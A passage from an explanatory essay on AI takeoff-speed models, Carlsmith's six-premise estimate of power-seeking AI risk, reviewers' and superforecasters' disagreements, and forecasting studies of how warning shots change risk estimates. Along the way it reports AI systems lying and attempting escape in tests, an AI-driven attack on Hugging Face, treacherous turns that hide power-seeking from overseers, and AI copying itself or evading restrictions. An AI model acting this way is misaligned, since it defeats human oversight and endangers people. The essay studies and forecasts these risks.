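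Eth and Davidson describe this with a number r, which is how many times software capacity doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software capacity is therefore proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power r, and each doubling of capacity takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI workforce has also doubled, so it does research twice as fast, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

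When r is 1, this factor is 1 and every doubling takes the same time. The doublings get shorter and progress accelerates when r is greater than 1, and they get longer and progress fades when r is less than 1. Here are two of Eth and Davidson's examples, both starting with a doubling that takes 30 days.

| Doubling | Days it takes if r = 0.7 | Days it takes if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
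| Second | 41 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 100 | 4.8 |
| Total for a 32-fold improvement | 300 | about 73 |

With r = 3, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than three months. That is impossible because no set of chips can run infinitely good software, so r must fall at some point. Nobody knows how much software could improve before r falls.

Even a fading loop could be alarming. A 32-fold improvement in 300 days is broadly similar to Eth and Davidson's very rough estimate of how fast the best AI systems were already improving when they wrote, including gains from more chips and more money. But the loop would start from AI that could already replace the world's best AI researchers. If the first doubling took only three days and r were 0.9, the first year would bring about five years' worth of progress at the old rate, and the second would bring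 about a year and a half's worth.

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. For language models, one analysis found that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every eight months. The price of running a model of a given standard halved about every 3.6 months, though partly because of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. They estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months and add that new abilities probably matter more than efficiency. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would make r greater than 1.

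### How likely a software explosion is

A follow-up from Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives a probability of about 60% that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. Both figures assume that AI has already fully automated AI research, so they cannot simply replace Davidson's 2023 distribution, which measures from a much earlier point. They also measure progress in years at recent rates, whereas Davidson's distribution uses the share of tasks that AI can do.

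The 20% may be too low. One author conceded in a comment that the uncertainty about how far software could improve was much wider than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would raise the chance of a very dramatic explosion.

Takeoff could also continue even if the software loop faded. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) also describes two slower loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI builds more of them. If the software loop faded at r = 0.7, the extra chips could still speed up AI progress again a few years later.

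The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 story, has also built a takeoff model. In it, AI first automates coding and then acquires "research taste", or good judgement about which experiments are worth running. Progress then accelerates only if taste improves quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. This is the same threshold as Eth and Davidson's, except that the quality of researchers matters more than their number.

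Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* uses the AI Futures model as an example of AI abilities growing quickly but smoothly. If physical technology lagged behind, a takeoff that looked gradual on a company's internal charts would still look abrupt to almost everybody else.

### Whether chips would hold the loop back

AI researchers need chips to run experiments that test their ideas. Eth and Davidson estimate that within a few years the chips needed to train a leading AI system could run many millions of copies of it. If all those copies do research but share a fixed supply of chips for experiments, most may spend their time waiting to run them.

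This objection also weakens the evidence that r is greater than 1. While software was improving so quickly, AI companies were also buying far more chips, so some of the progress that Eth and Davidson credit to researchers may have come from running more experiments. Suppose software doubles twice a year and total research effort, measured by people, doubles once a year. Then r is 2. But if effort doubles three times a year once experiments are counted, r is only about 0.67, and the loop fades. I made these numbers up, but they show how the same record of progress can support either conclusion.

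Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. If an algorithm needs half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on it. Algorithms have improved this way often enough that Eth and Davidson think the loop could continue with a fixed supply of chips. Their reply is weaker if ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones, because researchers would then have to keep testing at the largest scale their chips allow.

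Training time is a related problem. If each new generation of AI takes three months to train, software cannot double every week. But more efficient training can also be quicker. If each run took half as long as the last, a series that began with a 90-day run would never total more than 180 days. However, a company that uses a gain in efficiency to finish sooner cannot also use it to train a bigger model.

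### Whether physical experiments would

AI faces a different bottleneck when it has to learn about the physical world. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that intelligence helps a researcher choose what to test but does not speed up the test. For example, a more intelligent researcher still has to wait just as long for cells to grow.

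Luuk turns this into a simple model. A researcher of intelligence β, between 0 and 1, picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction q of the hypotheses are useful, the chance that the next test is useful is

β + (1 − β)q

If half of all hypotheses are useful, a superintelligent researcher with β = 0.9 has a 95% chance of picking a useful one to test, and an ordinary researcher with β = 0.1 has a 55% chance. The superintelligence is then less than twice as fast. If almost none are useful, it is nearly nine times as fast, but never more than nine. If a new technology takes 100 useful discoveries, hardly any hypotheses are useful, and each test takes a week, the ordinary researcher needs about 19 years and the superintelligent one about two. The superintelligence has a large advantage, but people still have about two years to notice.

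In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher that always chose the best hypothesis took 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were fast. Requiring permission for some steps also reduced the advantage of superintelligence over ordinary intelligence, from 8.6 times to 2.8 times in the fast, purely digital case. A superintelligent researcher wastes so little time on bad ideas that waiting for permission takes up a large share of its time.

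The model leaves out several ways around the bottleneck. An AI could run a thousand laboratories at once, design one experiment that settles many hypotheses, or replace some experiments with simulations. Luuk also accepts that an AI might already know enough to cause a catastrophe, or might need only digital experiments, which are fast. The software loop relies mostly on digital experiments, so the need for physical ones could delay new weapons or factories without delaying superintelligence. People would then see fewer signs of superintelligence while it was being developed.

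Luuk defines a "fast" takeoff as one lasting from minutes to a couple of weeks, and counts months as slow. His argument could be right about takeoffs lasting days without ruling out one lasting six months, which most people would now call fast.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

There was once very little data to check these models against, but AI companies now measure how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. It had reported earlier that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May.

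Despite this, Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Davidson's formula implies that fully automating 26% of research tasks should speed research up by between 1.35 and 2.5 times. His own guesses are near the bottom of that range, so the lack of a doubling is roughly what he would expect. Automating 80% of the tasks should speed research up at least fivefold, so unless the formula is badly wrong, an AI that writes 80% of the code is doing much less than 80% of the research.

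OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it, and they had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

None of this shows whether r is above or below 1. A company whose research goes 1.5 times as fast with AI could be on either side, because r depends on how much harder each further improvement is to find. Under the formula, most of the acceleration also comes near the end. Automating half of all tasks guarantees only a doubling, but automating 95% lets people put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5%. A modest speed-up in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against an explosive one later, especially since Claude's share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months.

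Sarma and colleagues propose treating 50% automation of AI research as a trigger for abandoning plans that assume a long wait for AGI. Davidson's formula implies that research at that point would go at least twice as fast. Sarma and colleagues also want outsiders to test takeoff models as rigorously as climate models are tested, and AI companies to measure research automation in a standard way. The companies have access to much more information than outsiders do, but each has commercial reasons not to share it.

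### How speed bears on the risk

People may have less time to prevent a disaster than the full length of a takeoff. Davidson thinks AI will be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it can disempower humanity. AI could therefore gain that ability before the end of takeoff as he defines it, in which case the last part of a three-year takeoff would be too late for prevention.

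People may not notice even a takeoff that lasts years, because Davidson measures its length by what AI could do, whether or not firms have adopted it. If AI is aligned, he weakly expects it to take about ten years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, because of regulation, caution and resistance from workers. If it is misaligned, its effect on the world could jump when AI systems realise that they can take over and try to. He gives about a 15% chance that AI will add less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy before some AI could disempower humanity, though he called that figure especially unreliable. In that scenario, governments that waited for economic upheaval before acting would act too late.

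Takeoff speed also depends partly on how people respond to AI progress. Davidson thinks takeoff might last more than five years partly because people may become worried and deliberately slow down. Eth and Davidson similarly imagine people putting up barriers when progress frightens them and removing the barriers when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during COVID-19. A forecaster who takes a long takeoff from Davidson's distribution, and then lowers their risk estimate further because people would react to warnings, may be counting the same reaction twice.

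These models do not estimate the risk of disempowerment at each takeoff speed, so a forecaster has to supply those numbers. For example, someone might believe the risk is 40% in a takeoff shorter than a year and 10% in a longer one. Davidson's main forecast gives a 25% chance of a takeoff that short, which makes the total risk 17.5%. If AGI is much easier to train, he raises that chance to 40%, and the total risk becomes 22%. But changing the risk in longer takeoffs from 10% to 30% raises the total under the main forecast from 17.5% to 32.5%, and takeoff models provide no way to check whether that change is right.

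## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of disempowerment

Takeoff models don't estimate the risk of disempowerment, so forecasters have to estimate it another way. In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith divided the path to existential catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives his estimate of the chance that all six come true by 2070.

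Carlsmith's argument is about APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they can predict what gaining power over people would do for them. AlphaGo, the Go program, plans its moves but has no model of anything beyond the board, so it isn't an APS system.

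| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
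| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10% without giving new figures for the premises. Certainty that APS systems are coming would raise the product only to 7.9%, so he had presumably become more pessimistic about some of the later premises too.

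Carlsmith gives the alignment premise only 40% because developers just need a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and they can limit what it is able to do. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone deploys them, unless those systems are deceiving their testers. He still expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation.

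### Where speed and warnings come in

Carlsmith thinks the risk could be serious without a fast takeoff, but speed and warnings still affect several of his probabilities, most of all the 40% for disempowerment. He assigns that 40% on the condition that misaligned AI has already done more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. It is therefore largely an estimate of how often people would fail to correct the problem after a disaster of that size. Carlsmith is more hopeful about correction in slower takeoffs, which leave time to learn from failures and change the rules.

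Warnings also affect the 65% estimate for trillion-dollar damage. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots before any damage on that scale, so the damage happens only if people have failed to respond adequately. This makes the next step more worrying, because people who have mishandled several small warnings may well mishandle a large one. But a large disaster could also provoke a much stronger reaction, and Carlsmith can imagine frightened governments agreeing to worldwide bans that would have seemed out of the question before.

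Carlsmith thinks early warnings are better than late ones because weak systems are easier to stop and researchers have longer to work out what went wrong. But there is a limit to how early a useful warning can come. An AI can't pretend to be safe during testing unless it knows what testing is, and he doesn't count GPT-3's false statements as a warning about this kind of deception.

Even when a warning gets everyone's attention, the problem may be too hard to solve, or developers may hide the symptoms by retraining the system. If a safer method costs more or produces a less capable AI, cautious developers will fall behind careless ones. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the issue began to get attention at the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, yet the problem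 was still getting worse when he wrote.

Warnings may become rarer as systems get better at avoiding detection, and developers could conclude that earlier systems misbehaved out of stupidity and that smarter ones no longer do. Carlsmith adds that there may never be a period in which AI systems grab power openly and clumsily. An AI that understands why money and computers would be useful to it probably also understands why it shouldn't get caught stealing them. Even in a slow takeoff, AI systems could come to understand both at the same time, so a treacherous turn could happen with hardly any warning.

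But an AI that seeks power may still fail to gain or keep it. It might need factories, laboratories or many chips, all of which are hard to hide. It would also face better defences than those of 2021, some of them run by other AI systems. Carlsmith therefore thinks people might contain a series of increasingly serious failures, each of which could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements.

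### How far the answer moves

If APS systems are certain to be possible by 2070 and Carlsmith's other numbers stay the same, the probability of existential catastrophe is 7.9%. The table below shows how this probability changes with the chance that trillion-dollar damage escalates to disempowerment. The values of 0.2 and 0.7 are only illustrations.

| Chance that the damage grows into disempowerment | Disempowerment by 2070 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
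|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 0.4 (Carlsmith's value) | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| 0.7 | 14.6% | 13.8% |

Someone might choose 0.2 for a slow takeoff in which governments act decisively after the first disaster, and 0.7 for a fast one in which they have no time to act. The resulting difference of about ten percentage points in the risk of existential catastrophe probably understates the effect of a good response, because people who respond well to warnings would also prevent some of the trillion-dollar disasters. If they cut the chance of such a disaster from 65% to 40% in the 0.2 case, the risk falls from 4.0% to 2.4%.

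If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, there are two reasons to raise the probabilities of the later premises as well as the first. One reason Carlsmith gave for hope about alignment was that 50 years is a long time to make progress, and researchers will have had only a fraction of that time. Four decades will also remain before 2070 in which something could go wrong.

Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises give overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varies between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind.

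### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and assign their own probabilities to the premises. According to the form they filled in, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, even rough probabilities for loosely worded claims are better than words like "plausible". Twelve reviewers published overall estimates of the risk by 2070, with a median of about 3%. The estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to above 77%, from Soares. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah separately applied his own probabilities to Carlsmith's argument and got about 4%.

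In a second review, Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to recruit superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on short-range questions. They first made forecasts alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports their median forecasts. The table compares these with the answers of three of the original reviewers: the philosopher David Wallace, an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, and Kokotajlo.

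| Premise | Carlsmith | Wallace | Engineer | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 65% | 10% | 90% | 77% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 30% | 80% | 75% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 10% | 90% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | not given | 70% | 98% | 40% |
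| Overall estimate | 5% | 2% | 2% | 65% | 1% |

Wallace and the engineer both arrive at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will build APS systems by 2070 and is pessimistic about what happens if they do. The engineer thinks APS systems are very likely but expects warning shots to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster. If one happened anyway, the engineer would give humanity only a 10% chance of keeping control, so on this view warnings are mostly useful before a disaster that large.

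Other reviewers disagreed about correction. Leopold Aschenbrenner put the chance that damage grows into disempowerment at 20%, because he thinks correction is fairly easy unless takeoff is explosive or many AI systems keep up the same deception for a long time. Kokotajlo, who put it at 95%, wrote in his review that much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, and that there are many ways we could fail to get suitable ones. Neel Nanda wanted Carlsmith to make warning shots a separate variable, which would have let readers see how much they matter.

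In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares doubts that a trillion-dollar warning will come, because he thinks few systems will be able to do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone. He argues that small improvements in the quality of thinking can make a big difference to results. A million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for a task that 14-year-olds could manage, and AI might cross a gap like that in a weekend. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this argument and said he was considering a higher probability of disempowerment after trillion-dollar damage.

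They disagreed more sharply about how people would respond. Soares called COVID-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and bet that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith pointed to the strong reaction against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were much smaller disasters. He then imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a bioweapon before governments stop it by turning off the internet. He thought countries might respond by threatening to bomb one another's largest computing centres. Soares agreed that this particular disaster might be enough, but thought an AI was very unlikely to be capable of that much damage but no more.

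The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the rest much lower ones. Multiplying their medians gives about a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage by 2070 but only a 0.5% chance of disempowerment, so they expected people to recover from 19 out of 20 such disasters. That expectation is the biggest source of their disagreement with Carlsmith, whose premises imply a 5.4% chance of disempowerment.

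The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that as substantially a question of ethics, so it is fairer to compare the disempowerment figures. The time limit also matters. The superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response, because the superforecasters' written arguments hadn't moved him much and their track record on questions decades away is less proven. But he admitted that he would have become more confident if they had given higher numbers, so to be consistent, he had to become at least a little less confident when they didn't.

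### Whether multiplying premises makes the risk look too small

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method tends to produce a low answer whatever the subject. People like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they give each step a probability not too far from 50%. Six steps at 50% multiply to about 1.6%, and three multiply to 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares suspects it comes mostly from the number of steps.

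Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a three-premise version of the argument, whose probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% also multiply to about 5%. But he chose those numbers to be consistent with the longer version, so the agreement between the two is a weak check. Soares's own probabilities gave 77% with three premises and 69% with six. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, compared with his overall estimate of 65%, though the overall estimate may include disasters the premises don't cover.

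The superforecasters' direct estimate was also higher than their premise estimates imply, at 1% compared with 0.2%. This gap is weaker evidence for Soares than it looks, because multiplying medians can produce a gap even if nobody is biased. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises probabilities of 10% and 90%, a second gives 90% and 10%, and a third gives 10% to both. The median for each premise is 10%, so multiplying the medians gives 1%. But multiplying each forecaster's own probabilities gives 9%, 9% and 1%, and the median of those is 9%.

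Soares also objects that Carlsmith lists everything that must go wrong for humanity to lose, when he could have listed everything that must go right for it to survive. For example, survival might require 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. If those have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without meeting all three conditions, for example if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem.

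Carlsmith also defends long arguments where the subject calls for them. If someone predicts that lightning will hit you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, you should multiply the probabilities of those events. For an AI catastrophe to happen, AI must at least arrive, be hard to align and defeat every attempt to stop it. In a reply to a commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he adds that treating a claim as a single step can hide how many things it requires.

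Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives the right answer if forecasters fully update on each earlier premise, but this is hard to do when the premises share a cause. Imagine that governments and AI companies are equally likely to turn out competent or incompetent. If they are competent, there is a 20% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster and a 20% chance that any such disaster grows into disempowerment. If they are incompetent, both chances are 80%. Each premise has an average probability of 50%, so a forecaster who ignores the shared cause multiplies them and gets 25%. But 80% of the disasters happen under incompetent institutions, so the chance of disempowerment after a disaster is 68%, and the correct total is 34%.

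Takeoff speed could link the premises in the same way, because a fast takeoff leaves less time both to prevent a disaster and to recover from one. Carlsmith lists it as a possible shared cause, along with general incompetence and the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". One premise being true can also make another less likely. If alignment is obviously hard, developers may become more careful, which would make a trillion-dollar disaster less likely. A successful warning shot has the same effect on developers. In such cases, someone who assumes that all the bad outcomes go together will overestimate the risk.

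Another objection is that the evidence for the premises may be too weak to justify their probabilities. Carlsmith assumes that AI systems with many different goals would find power useful, and some researchers have tried to prove this mathematically. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to such theorems, including theorems by Benson-Tilsen and Soares and by Turner and colleagues. If Thorstad is right, anyone who relied on those proofs should lower their estimate. But Carlsmith's argument is mostly informal, and flaws in the theorems would not be evidence that AI won't seek power.

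Carlsmith has his own doubts about the evidence. His argument describes a very specific way the future could go, and he expects most such predictions to be wrong. He also notes that the people he talks to most about AI risk tend to be worried about it already.

### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 changes

Carlsmith's premises are too broad for any single experiment to settle. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates them as narrower claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, and that some misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals.

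Recent evidence has raised the probability of the feasibility premise the most. Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power includes hacking, as in the Hugging Face break-in, and scientific research, some of which OpenAI's "research intern" can now do. These systems may not yet meet his full definition of an APS system, since people still often have to step in. But a 35% chance that nobody can build one by 2070 now looks much too high.

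The incentives premise has also become more likely. Most of Carlsmith's doubt about it was that businesses might get what they needed from specialised tools that don't plan or understand the wider world. AI companies have instead put much effort into agents that work for hours at a time.

The evidence on alignment is harder to interpret. The lies and escape attempts in tests, and the real attack on Hugging Face, show that developers can't yet reliably prevent such behaviour. But the premise is that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and people caught these failures. Carlsmith expected weak systems to misbehave in noticeable ways, even in futures that turn out well. The failures are therefore a reason to raise his 40%, though perhaps not by much.

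No AI incident so far has caused close to $1 trillion of damage, so whether people could recover from a disaster of that size has not been directly tested. Small incidents can provide evidence about whether companies and governments respond to early warnings, which is relevant to both the damage and disempowerment premises. Whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe depends on what makes a future good, which no incident can settle.

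If the first two premises both rise to 95%, Carlsmith's probability of disempowerment goes from 5.4% to 9.4%. Certainty about both would raise it only to 10.4%. Anyone who uses his framework and gets a much higher number must therefore be more pessimistic than he was in 2021 about alignment, preventing a large disaster or recovering from one.

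## Two forecasting studies on how warning shots change risk estimates

Carlsmith's premises don't include warning shots, but the Forecasting Research Institute asked about them directly in two studies. In both, forecasters estimated the risk from AI by 2100, then estimated it again assuming some earlier event had happened. Those who already worried about AI often answered that a warning shot would make them more worried. This is weak evidence about whether a warning would make the world safer, because a warning can be a sign of danger and still reduce the danger.

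### How the first study worked

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for events in the coming decades that would reveal the most about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. In a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then named events that would change it. The researchers turned the answers into 75 yes-or-no questions that later events could settle.

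"Extinction" here means that fewer than 5,000 people remain alive, with AI as a direct cause, which is much narrower than disempowerment.

The researchers then put a shortlist of the questions to eight sceptical superforecasters, whose estimates of extinction risk averaged 0.25%, and 11 worried experts, whose estimates averaged about 17%. The researchers picked both groups partly for their views, so the gap between them doesn't show what superforecasters and experts in general believe. The superforecasters answered nearly every question, but each expert answered only three or six, chosen at random. A different set of four to six experts answered each question.

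### Measuring what an event would teach

An event can be terrifying and still not worth watching for, because it almost certainly won't happen. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ranked events by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn from finding out whether the event happens. Write U for extinction caused by AI and C for the event. The measure relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard score for how far a new probability p has moved from an old probability q:

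D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value of information is the average of this score over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

The best possible source of information would be a crystal ball that reveals whether U itself will happen. Its value is

−P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U))

and the published rankings give each event's value as a percentage of this maximum.

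For example, one superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, but at 10% if AI systems shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life by 2030. The forecaster gave that event only a 0.5% chance. It still scores 25% of the maximum under the formula, because half of the forecaster's total risk comes from futures where the event happens (0.5% of 10% is 0.05%).

These were the superforecasters' five highest-ranked events.

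| Event | Deadline | Average chance of the event | Average factor by which it multiplies the risk | Share of maximum value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes mass deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.34% |
| "Administrative disempowerment" warning shot | 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% |
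| "Power-seeking behavior" warning shot | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens are feasible | 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% |

The figures in the last column are not probabilities, and the top two each depend heavily on one person. The 3.55% is the average for eight people, one of whose answers scored 25%, while the other seven average about 0.5%. The 13-fold increase in risk comes from the same person, who would raise their estimate a hundredfold. The other seven, on average, wouldn't change theirs.

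McCaslin and colleagues kept these extreme answers because one outlier in a tiny sample may represent a group of people who would share that view in a larger one. That is reasonable, but they found no statistically significant differences between events with similar deadlines, and another eight superforecasters could easily have ranked the events differently.

The experts' scores showed one significant pattern, with later events scoring higher. Events with deadlines between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum value, compared with 0.63% for events by 2030. The highest-scoring question, at 14.7%, was whether an aligned AGI would exist by 2070. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to act on early warnings, because the experts expected to learn most from evidence that might come too late.

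### What counted as a warning

An "administrative disempowerment" warning shot happens if, by 2030, AI systems do at least one of these things:

- cut off at least 1% of a country's population from all or a significant part of their money for a year or more, or freeze domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of its GDP for as long;
- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election, including by throwing out their votes;
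- restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for at least three months, through travel bans or by revoking documents such as passports;
- restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for more than 10% of a country's population for at least three months;
- legally restrict more than 5% of a country's citizens from certain kinds or areas of housing or employment for at least a year.

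None of this requires a misaligned AI. A government could order all of it, and some of it is fairly ordinary. British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over possible financial crime, more than one for every hundred residents. If banks handed that job to AI and the freezes lasted long enough, a country might meet the first criterion without anyone thinking AI had gone wrong.

The "power-seeking behavior" warning shot is closer to what most people in this debate mean by the term. It happens if, by 2050, developers try to disable or destroy an AI system of their own that cost at least $5 million to develop, whether they choose to or a regulator makes them. The system must first have done at least one of these things autonomously:

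- taken a large amount of computing power;
- opened or taken control of a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet;
- tried to manipulate people into acting on its behalf;
- infiltrated the control system of infrastructure or a factory;
- acquired, seized or interfered with weapons;
- taken steps to copy itself or to get around attempts to restrict it;
- hacked something or launched a cyberattack.

An AI that opens a Bitcoin wallet and one that seizes a missile battery both count, so a forecaster's answer depends a lot on which one they imagine.

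The definition of the mass-death event includes a weak response. By 2050, AI must cause more than a million deaths within a single year, and a panel of experts must find that nobody in charge of the AI intended them. Within the next two years, a panel must also judge that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar disaster in the following three years by less than 10%. The researchers didn't ask about the same disaster followed by a good response, so their 23-fold increase combines the effect of the deaths with the effect of knowing that governments then did little about them, and the two can't be separated.

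### Why a warning raised the experts' estimates

The experts gave the administrative warning a 37% chance of happening by 2030. If it happened, their average estimate of extinction risk would rise from 17% to about 32%. If it didn't, the estimate would be less than half as high. They gave the power-seeking warning a 54% chance of happening by 2050, with a risk of about 24% if it happened and 10% if it didn't. These risk estimates are rough because McCaslin and colleagues took the average proportional change among the few experts who answered each question and applied it to the whole group's 17%.

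A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary found the first result surprising. The reader agreed that a warning shot would probably mean AI was more dangerous than people had thought, but said it could also spur AI companies, governments and the public into action. The reader asked why the experts were so confident that the risk would go up overall.

This is partly because AI systems keeping 5% of a population out of certain jobs by 2030 would mean that AI had gained a great deal of control over daily life within a few years, and that the people who gave it that control had been careless. Something worse could also happen in the seventy years left before 2100.

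The wording of the question also excludes many of the cases in which a warning worked. The expert who first suggested this event described a warning followed by an insufficient response, such as a "crappy workaround" or "security theater". The researchers left the response out of the final criteria, but because of the time limits, whether an event counts still depends partly on the response. If a government discovers that AI has frozen people's savings and releases the money within a week, the event doesn't count. It counts only if the freeze lasts a year, by which time people have failed to fix it.

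A third warning shot in the study would change the experts' risk estimates much less. A public report from a leading AI company that one of its most advanced systems had behaved deceptively would be enough to meet its criteria, as would some other events. The experts gave this warning shot a 66% chance by 2030 and would raise their estimates by only about a tenth if it happened. It has probably happened already, since AI systems have lied to their developers in tests. People don't learn very much from an event they already expected, so some of the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares complain about may have come from people who had already taken such incidents into account, though probably not most of it.

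### What a warning reveals and what it causes

A forecast conditional on a warning shot depends on both what the warning reveals about the world and what it causes people to do. One can raise the risk estimate while the other lowers it, as in this invented example.

| Alignment is | Probability | Chance of a warning | Risk with a warning | Risk without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
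| Easy | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A warning lowers the risk whether alignment is hard or easy, because people respond to it. But warnings are much more common when alignment is hard. The overall chance of a warning is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25, and 0.18 of that comes from the hard case. Somebody who sees a warning should therefore raise the probability that alignment is hard from 30% to 72%. The risk is then

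0.72 × 0.4 + 0.28 × 0.02 ≈ 29%

If no warning comes, the probability that alignment is hard falls to 16%, and the risk is

0.16 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.03 ≈ 11%

Warnings lower the risk by almost four percentage points, from 17.1% if people never got one to 13.4% if they always did. The risk is still nearly three times as high with a warning as without one, because warnings are more likely to occur when the danger is already greater.

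A forecast like this would show lower risk with a warning than without one only if people responded extremely well. In the example, the warning would have to cut the risk when alignment is hard from 50% to below about 14%.

The error can also go the other way. The same reader mentioned treacherous turns, which would make warnings rarer when alignment is hard. Suppose the chance of a warning in that case is 0.05 and everything else stays the same. The risk is then about 9% given a warning and 18% given none. Part of that difference arises because a warning is now evidence that alignment is not hard, so a forecaster who attributed all nine points to people's response would greatly overestimate how much that response helps.

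Someone who has just heard about an incident and wants to know how worried to be should use the 29%. But a company deciding whether to make an incident public needs to know what the publicity would cause, which the 29% doesn't measure. The conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues recommend don't ordinarily isolate the effect of an action either. Forecasters could estimate that effect better by comparing two futures with the same incident, one in which the public hears about it and one in which the company keeps it secret.

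### The adversarial collaboration

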